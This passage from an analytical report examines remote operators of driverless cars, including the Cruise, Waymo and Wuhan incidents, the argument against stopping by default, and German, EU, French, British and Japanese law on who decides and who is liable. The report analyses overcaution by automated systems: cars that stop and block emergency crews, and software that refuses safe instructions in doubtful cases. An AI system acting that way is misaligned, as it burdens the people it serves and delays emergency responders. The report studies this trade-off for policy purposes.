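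After the crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car left the traffic lane on an operator's directions. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl ran out from between two vehicles in a queue. The car braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services before directing the car out of the lane, and it later waited at the kerb for the police.

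Unlike the Cruise car, the car in Santa Monica stayed still until someone had looked at the scene. But the Santa Monica crash was much easier to judge, since the girl had walked away and nobody was under the car. The board does not say how long the car stood in its lane or what the operator checked before she moved it.

After a crash, Waymo's cars do not always wait for an operator's confirmation before pulling over. Avoiding Cruise's mistake of pulling over with a person under the car therefore depends on whether their software can detect that person.

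### The case against stopping by default

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) argues that developers rely too much on the minimal risk condition. A car that slows or stops when its software is uncertain reduces its own risk of a collision. But stopping assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and at a fire or on a narrow street they may not be able to. The stop then shifts the risk and the work to other people, including the emergency crews who have to deal with the car.

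Their evidence is a table of eleven incidents and recurring problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, cars pulled over as their designers intended, but in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. The table also includes the Austin shooting. By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

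The table is weaker evidence against stopping than it first appears. Four of its eleven entries concern cars that moved when they should not have, such as one that drove away from police officers and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Another concerns a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues say their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Stops that prevent crashes also seldom appear in news reports or hearings. The table therefore shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does more harm than moving would have.

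Tandon and colleagues consider the safe stop right for a car with a mechanical failure or degraded sensors, but they want cars to cooperate better with people on the scene. A car should recognise a police officer's gestures, understand spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and use published data about roadworks and kerbs to choose a better place to stop. They also want better remote assistance and remote driving for cases the software cannot resolve.

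Gesture recognition already works fairly well in tests. In one study, software interpreted a traffic controller's gestures correctly almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. But the tests used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather common at emergencies. The software must also determine whether the person gesturing has authority. A sensible design would have the car stop for almost anyone who signals it to, since a needless stop usually does little harm, but move on a "go" signal only with high confidence that the person is an officer and the path is clear.

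Developers reply, with good reason, that a stationary car is usually safer than one that somebody moves with only a partial view. Waymo similarly defends its confirmation requests by saying its cars wait so that they do not enter a junction inappropriately. The Cruise crash is the best evidence for this view. In the recall report published by NHTSA, Cruise explained that its software moved a car after a collision to minimise safety risks "and other disruption", which means the car dragged the woman partly because its designers did not want it to block traffic.

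This reply is convincing when there may be a person under or beside the car. It is less convincing at a dark signal, where the car's own sensors can detect the crossing traffic and nobody needs to move it remotely. It also does not justify stopping in a middle lane when the car could safely reach the shoulder. Smith wants the J3016 standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that needs help and pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

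A rule that is safe for each car on its own can be unsafe for a fleet. The earlier error calculation treated each needless stop as a separate and fairly small harm, which is reasonable for one car on a quiet street. But when hundreds of cars stop in the same district, each can lengthen the delay for the others and for every ambulance behind them.

### Four ways to clear the road

The table estimates how much each of four remedies could have helped. The estimates for Wuhan assume that the connection had failed.

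| Remedy | Austin shooting | San Francisco power cut | Wuhan outage | Cruise crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger remote control | Possibly, if an operator had connected at once | Little, because operators were already overloaded | None | None, because there was no time |
| Control for police and firefighters | It worked in under three minutes | It worked for a few cars | Possibly, one car at a time | None, because the car moved within seconds |
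| Field crews | Probably too slow | Moved about 60 cars | Possibly, but slowly | None |
| Better onboard judgement | Possibly, if the car had kept clear of the ambulance | Much, because cars would have sent fewer requests | Much, if the cars had pulled over by themselves | Much, if the software had kept the car still |

Stronger remote control is most useful when one car is stuck and an operator is free. Tesla's low-speed remote driving and Waymo's 2 mph tool are meant for that situation. In a mass stoppage, remote driving could lengthen the queue of cars waiting for help, because driving a car out of a junction takes an operator longer than answering "yes". If a confirmation takes 30 seconds and a remote drive takes three minutes, the same staff can help only a sixth as many cars.

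Police officers and firefighters are often already at the scene and can see all of it. In San Francisco, they first try to direct the car with hand signals, according to SFMTA. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and loudspeaker. If the operator can't reposition the car, the company may release control to them. Every step delays the work they came to do, and Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, objects to them becoming "default roadside assistance".

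Emergency crews would get control of the car faster with a physical key that needed no phone call, like the keys that fire crews use to override lifts. Unlike a QR code, the key would also work when the phone network is down. A thief could copy it, but a developer could reduce that danger by limiting the car to walking pace while the key is in use and recording who used it.

Field crews can retrieve a car without a connection to it or a working ADS, so they are still needed when a battery is flat or a sensor is broken. According to a Waymo spokesperson, the company's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the power cut. But crews travel on the same congested roads as everyone else. In the case of the delayed ambulance, staff were still asking for a field team's arrival time 27 minutes after their first call.

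Better onboard judgement is the only one of the four that works immediately, without a connection and in every car at once. It is also the hardest to achieve, and when it fails, nobody may be able to intervene, as the Cruise crash showed. Some of the improvement can come from outside information. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which might keep cars away from a fire so they don't block anyone. At the March hearing, Cooper could not commit to this.

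Developers could also set a separate rule for each type of question that tells the car what to do if no one answers. At a dark traffic signal, the car could wait 30 seconds and then cross as it would at a four-way stop. Behind a school bus, it could keep waiting. After a collision with a pedestrian, it could stay where it is until someone confirms that nobody is under the car, even if that blocks the road.

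## What the law says about the last word and who answers for it

Developers cannot always choose these rules themselves. German law specifies what a driverless vehicle must do when a remote operator sends it a dangerous instruction. Most other laws cover only part of the question, and they differ on whether the operator may order a manoeuvre, whether the vehicle may or must refuse it, and who can stop the vehicle.

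### Germany's duty to refuse

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l, on driverless vehicles, to the Road Traffic Act. The current text, as amended in May 2026, is in the justice ministry's edition of the Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). The Act calls the remote operator the technical supervisor. She must be a natural person, and she can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but cannot drive it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "No driver" and "No remote driving" among the starting points for the law.

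Suppose a car under these rules comes up behind the parked van and can pass only by crossing a solid line. Crossing it would break traffic law, so the car must first enter a minimal risk condition. It must then propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data she needs to decide on them. She has a duty to release a manoeuvre if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. A supervisor who refused every crossing out of caution would therefore be neglecting that duty.

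The supervisor can also set a manoeuvre herself when some other problem keeps the vehicle from managing alone. The vehicle requests an instruction in good time and carries it out with its own steering and brakes, but it must check the manoeuvre first. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead enter a minimal risk condition. German law requires this safeguard, which US companies describe as a feature of their products.

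The duty covers only danger to people, so it does not apply to an instruction that would only scrape a parked car, although the vehicle must also have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. The Act sets no threshold for how likely the danger must be. If the software estimates a 1 per cent chance that a cyclist is hidden from view, the wording does not settle whether the manoeuvre "would endanger" anyone. The manufacturer must choose a threshold, and the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal authority that approves vehicles, must accept the design.

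The German rule also does not cover a supervisor's answers to the vehicle's questions. The duty to check applies to a manoeuvre that the supervisor has set, and "the signals are off" is not a manoeuvre. If the software accepts that answer as fact and plans its own way past a bus, the supervisor has not set a manoeuvre for it to refuse. The vehicle can check manoeuvres better than it can check such answers, which it often cannot check at all.

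The rules for stopping are simpler. The supervisor or the passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the Act gives the vehicle no right to refuse. The vehicle must then bring itself into a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Because the vehicle still chooses the place, it may not stop at once, which is useful on a motorway but less so when there is a fallen cable ahead.

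The short list of requirements in Library of Congress (2021) includes the supervisor's power to deactivate the vehicle but omits the passengers' power to do so and the vehicle's duty to refuse, so English-speaking readers can easily miss them.

The German rules let any of the three parties stop the vehicle, but require both the supervisor and the vehicle to approve an unusual manoeuvre. In the earlier calculation, requiring both approvals let through the fewest unsafe manoeuvres but caused the most needless stops.

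The November 2023 edition from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, Germany's justice ministry, already had the same wording on refusal and deactivation. At that time a manufacturer needed a German operating permit, but the ministry's 2026 text also accepts an EU type approval. A vehicle with an EU type approval must still meet the German technical requirements, including the duty to refuse.

### How a stopped vehicle gets moving again in Germany

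A refusal leaves the vehicle standing in the road. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the supervisor may end the minimal risk condition only after investigating why the vehicle entered it and whether it needed to. She must also document the result. If a defect caused the stop, she must arrange for manual driving until the defect is repaired.

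These steps would take time in a large fleet. If each of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut had required a three-minute investigation, the work would have taken about 80 hours, or about seven people working from noon to 11 p.m. The evening peak would have required many more people. This is an upper estimate for three-minute investigations, because some of the stops might not count as minimal risk conditions.

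Under the ordinance, if a stopped vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately, and an investigation using the stored data follows. This duty to clear the road does not include a power to overrule the vehicle. To clear a hundred cars from a ring road, as in Wuhan, the company would need many drivers or tow trucks.

German law requires the company that runs the vehicles, called the keeper, to show before it starts that a supervisor can deactivate them and release manoeuvres at all times throughout the operating area. If that is no longer assured, the authority must revoke the permit for the area. The ordinance gives no maximum response time, so after an evening like the one in San Francisco, a German authority would have to decide whether a release that arrives after five minutes still meets the requirement.

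Germany also requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. More than three penalty points disqualify her. She can pass work to assistants with at least three years' experience in the motor or transport trade. These assistants must take a yearly course that ends with a practical test on simulated breakdowns, and they need a licence if they release manoeuvres.

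Bitkom, a German digital industry association, objects in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to the requirement that the supervisor be a natural person. It wants companies to be able to hold the role and divide the work among staff with defined tasks, which it says would make larger fleets practical. The change would also move the supervisor's legal duties from an individual to an organisation. That could be fairer to staff who work under rules and time limits set by their employer, provided the company still had to record who made each decision.

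A separate 2025 ordinance covers remote driving and exempts remotely steered vehicles from certain traffic rules. *Bericht aus Deutschland* (Ortgiese, 2025) lists it with the Act and the 2022 ordinance as one of the legal bases for the field. The government regards remote control as another route to driverless services while automated vehicles still face technical obstacles, for example when a vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area.

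The two sets of rules resolve a dispute differently. The duty to refuse a manoeuvre applies to vehicles that drive themselves. A person who steers remotely does not need the vehicle to accept a manoeuvre, and because she is driving, she would ordinarily have a driver's responsibilities too. If a vehicle can switch between the two modes, its records have to show which one was active when something went wrong.

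### What the EU and France leave open

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As the French Ministry for Transportation summarised it in January 2024, a remote intervention operator may carry out the tasks of an operator on board "provided it is safe to do so". The definition does not assign that judgement to the operator or the software, so it leaves open who decides when the operator considers a move safe and the software calculates that it is not.

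The regulation requires manufacturers to study disagreements between the vehicle and the remote operator, but it does not specify whose decision prevails. If a design includes a remote operator, the approval tests must contain scenarios in which the operator overrides the ADS. The scenarios should also include problems such as an absent operator, and the authority must examine whether the manufacturer has analysed operators' errors and misunderstandings. Two vehicles could pass with opposite rules on whose decision prevails if each manufacturer showed that its rule was safe.

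After a stop, the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only once its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A similar rule applies after a crash, when the vehicle must be confirmed to be in a safe state. Since self-checks alone can be enough, the rule might not prevent a repeat of the Cruise accident. That car's software misjudged the collision, and a self-check using the same sensors could also have missed the woman.

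After the vehicle has stopped itself, the regulation allows a person at the scene to drive it by remote control from no more than 10 metres away, with the vehicle in direct view. This could help a field worker who reaches a blocked junction, but it would do little for a distant operator, whom the regulation forbids to drive.

French law gives the operator more explicit powers. She may activate or deactivate the system and instruct it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre. She needs official authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle. A decree of August 2022 separates her role from that of a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures.

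The French Ministry for Transportation reads this wording more narrowly than its apparent meaning, which would let the operator command the vehicle. The ministry distinguishes an instruction from a "pure command". When the system receives an instruction, it must carry out the requested action while keeping people safe, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre. The same applies when the operator approves a manoeuvre that the system has proposed.

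This reading seems to require the system to refuse an instruction it cannot carry out safely. But the same document accepts that an operator's intervention may override the system's action. Both can hold if the operator can overrule the system's choice of route or manoeuvre but not the actions it takes to protect people. The ministry does not explicitly make this distinction, and its document is a non-binding paper on method, so a French court could read the decree differently.

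### Britain, Japan and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. An operator who answers an occasional question does not affect that status, but one who watches a single car, ready to press a stop button, might. This gives developers a reason not to offer the supervision that makes a stop command useful.

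For journeys with no responsible person on board, the Act provides for licensed operators, which must detect and deal with problems. It has no rule for what happens when the vehicle's software calculates that an instruction is unsafe. The detailed regulations could settle more than the Act does. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. Each service needs a permit and a supervisor, who monitors the vehicle from inside or remotely and must respond when automated operation ends. The law does not treat the supervisor's work as driving. Like the British Act, it focuses on monitoring and response and does not settle whether the vehicle may reject a supervisor's instruction.

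Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer receives the notice whether the mistake began with the software or with a remote operator.

| Law | May the operator order a manoeuvre? | May or must the vehicle refuse? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | Yes, if the vehicle cannot manage alone | It must, if people would be in danger | Supervisor, passengers or the vehicle |
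| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | She may intervene if it is safe, but not drive | No express rule; tests must cover overrides | The vehicle; the operator's powers depend on the design |
| France, 2021 decree | Yes | No express rule; the ministry's reading implies it | The operator can interrupt a manoeuvre or deactivate the system |
| Britain, 2024 Act | No express rule | No express rule | Licensed operators must deal with problems |
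| Japan, Road Traffic Act | No express rule | No express rule | The supervisor must respond when automation ends |

### Is the operator a driver?

In the United States, much of the argument is about the word "driver". The companies hold that the ADS is always the driver, so a remote operator's mistake is never a driving mistake. Koopman disputes this by examining Waymo's February 2026 statement to a Senate committee that its vehicle is "always in charge" of the dynamic driving task and that an operator's contribution is "just one additional input".

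He points out that one can be in charge of a task without performing all of it. Watching the road is part of driving, so if the software cannot determine whether a traffic light is red and an operator tells it the colour, she has done part of the task that the software could not. This is true even if her answer is only one input among many, because an accelerator pedal has for decades been one input to a computer that works out how much torque reaches the wheels, and the person pressing it is still the driver.

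Koopman therefore writes that one could argue a Waymo car drops to Level 2, or supervised driver assistance, for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, and then returns to Level 4. J3016 allows a vehicle to change levels during a journey.

The pedal comparison gives a good reason to think that a remote operator can still be the driver even if the vehicle can refuse her instructions. Automatic emergency braking can override the driver of an ordinary car, and she is still considered the driver. But the timing differs, because a driver keeps adjusting the pedal as the road changes, whereas a remote operator sends an answer and may have disconnected before the car moves.

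The SAE definitions partly support each side. Performing only part of the driving task can count as remote driving, which supports Koopman's position. But remote assistance expressly includes giving information, such as the colour of a traffic light, and the software still has to plan and carry out the movement. The operator is therefore assisting, on the ordinary reading of the standard.

The Level 2 argument is weaker as a classification. A Level 2 driver watches the whole scene continuously and can take over immediately, whereas Waymo's operator sees the scene on request, has no brake pedal, and leaves avoiding other road users to the ADS. If the car were at Level 2 while it waited, it would lack a competent driver. That is a serious criticism of the arrangement, and perhaps the one Koopman intends, but it does not show that the operator is a Level 2 driver.

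The companies' view works only when the car can check what the remote operator tells it. If a passenger calls out that the light is green, a human driver remains responsible because she can look for herself. The same is true of a car that receives a suggested path and detects a cyclist in the way. A car that requests the colour of the light because it cannot determine it is more like a driver who has closed her eyes. She is still the driver, but the passenger's answer determines what happens.

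German and French law largely avoid this dispute. Under German law, the vehicle has no driver, but its supervisor needs a licence and training and has duties of her own. Those duties come with the job, so they apply without anyone having to prove that she was driving. US states could do the same, and several of the minimum rules Koopman proposes would fit such a law. He wants states to require a valid licence for the type of vehicle, training records, regular skill tests, and a log of who handled each session. He also wants them to require operators to work in a specified jurisdiction where the law can reach them.

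### Who answers for a wrong answer

In the Austin school bus case, a remote operator wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo car, which drove on without hurting anyone. If a child had been hurt, how would responsibility be divided among the operator who gave the answer, the employer who trained her and set her working conditions, the developer who built the software that relied on her, and the owner who put the car on the road?

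The companies' position suggests that the developer is responsible. If the ADS is always the driver and an operator's answer is only advice, the ADS decided to pass the bus. A company cannot easily tell regulators that its vehicle makes the final decision and then tell a court that the operator made it. Koopman would also hold the manufacturer of the computer driver responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if it acted on bad advice, because he would fault it for accepting that advice. If the computer can't handle a situation, he argues, it should hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the car safe during the handover.

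He strongly advises against holding the operator personally responsible instead. An operator held responsible in this way would be what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main function is to absorb the blame when an automated system fails. The operator in the Austin case worked from a screen, joined a scene already under way and answered a question somebody else had written. Blaming her alone would give her employer little reason to improve any of those conditions.

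Still, the law should not excuse operators altogether. Koopman imagines a version of the Cruise accident in which the car waits for instructions after the collision, and an operator tells it to pull over, then ignores signs that it is dragging someone. Few people would call her blameless, and a rule that protected her completely would also protect an operator who answered at random. A reasonable division would make the company pay for ordinary mistakes and reserve personal penalties for reckless ones. Koopman himself wants the law to be able to hold both remote assistants and remote drivers accountable for negligence or recklessness.

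The table applies these views to a case in which a vehicle followed a wrong answer and injured someone. In the German column, the answer is assumed to be a release or a manoeuvre set by the supervisor.

| Party | If the ADS is always the driver | Koopman's preferred rule | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not responsible as a driver, though possibly for careless advice | Within reach of the law for negligence or recklessness | Answers if she was at fault in assessing the manoeuvre |
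| Employer | Answers for careless staff and poor training | Answers for unsafe operator behaviour, even through a contractor | Must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are done, if it is the keeper |
| Developer | Answers for the driving decision | Primarily responsible | Answers if the vehicle failed to refuse a manoeuvre it should have refused |
| Owner or keeper | May receive the citation, as in Texas | Not the main target | Compensates the victim without proof of fault |

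Under German law, the victim can usually claim first from the keeper, who is liable for injuries from the vehicle's operation even if nobody made a mistake. The victim therefore does not have to find out who was at fault before receiving compensation. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the 2021 rules, also amended the compulsory insurance law so that the keeper's policy must cover the technical supervisor. The keeper's insurer can take up the question of fault with the manufacturer later.

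The manufacturer would be in a difficult position if the vehicle had carried out a plainly dangerous manoeuvre, because it must give the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, which include refusing such a manoeuvre. The supervisor's mistake would not excuse the vehicle's failure to check it. The supervisor and the manufacturer could both be at fault, since her duty to protect road safety and the requirement that the vehicle protect people apply to the same manoeuvre.

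Much of this allocation is theoretical for Waymo, because one company develops the driving system, runs the service and manages the remote operators. It matters more when different companies fill those roles. If a city bus company bought shuttles from one firm and hired remote operators from another, each could argue that somebody else had made the decision. Koopman addresses this situation by demanding that companies answer for their operators regardless of contractor arrangements.

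Koopman describes an extreme case set in Oklahoma, where the law makes the ADS responsible for obeying the rules of the road. A badly trained operator in Central America mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and tells the car to proceed, and the pedestrian dies. Koopman says "literally nobody" would be responsible. The worry is plausible for criminal penalties, because a court can't punish a computer and may be unable to reach the operator. But the claim goes too far when it comes to compensation, because the family could still sue the company over a defective product or over how it chose and trained its operators.

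To win such a case, however, the family would need to know what the operator saw and sent. Whenever the supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses, German law requires the keeper to store the times of releases, the link's latency and bandwidth, and all commands and information that the vehicle received from outside. On that wording, this includes messages from roadside equipment. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim under the same law. The EU regulation likewise requires an onboard recorder to store the vehicle's requests and the operator's input. US companies treated comparable details as trade secrets when Senator Markey requested them.

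### Who answers for a refused instruction

Suppose instead that the operator sends a correct path, the car rejects it because it detects an obstacle that isn't there, and an ambulance behind the car loses ten minutes. The operator acted correctly. If the ADS is the driver, the refusal was a driving decision, and the developer should answer for it as it would for a wrong turn. The operator's employer may share the blame if it had no field crew within reach.

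A claim for the delay would be harder to win than one for a collision. The patient would have to show that the ten-minute delay made the illness worse, and the company could reply that its car had acted with proper caution. That reply is persuasive only if the sensors had some real evidence of danger. If caution were always an excuse, developers would have no reason to reduce false alarms.

German law contains some of that imbalance. A vehicle that carries out a dangerous manoeuvre breaches an explicit requirement, but no equally specific rule forbids it to refuse a safe one. A manufacturer that wants to avoid trouble will therefore tend to set its software to refuse in doubtful cases. The approval rules partly offset this. According to the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt may approve a vehicle only if its operation does not impair the safety and flow of traffic, and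 must withdraw the approval if its operation may impair them. A fleet that repeatedly blocked roads by refusing good instructions could therefore lose its approval, even if no single refusal had caused an injury.
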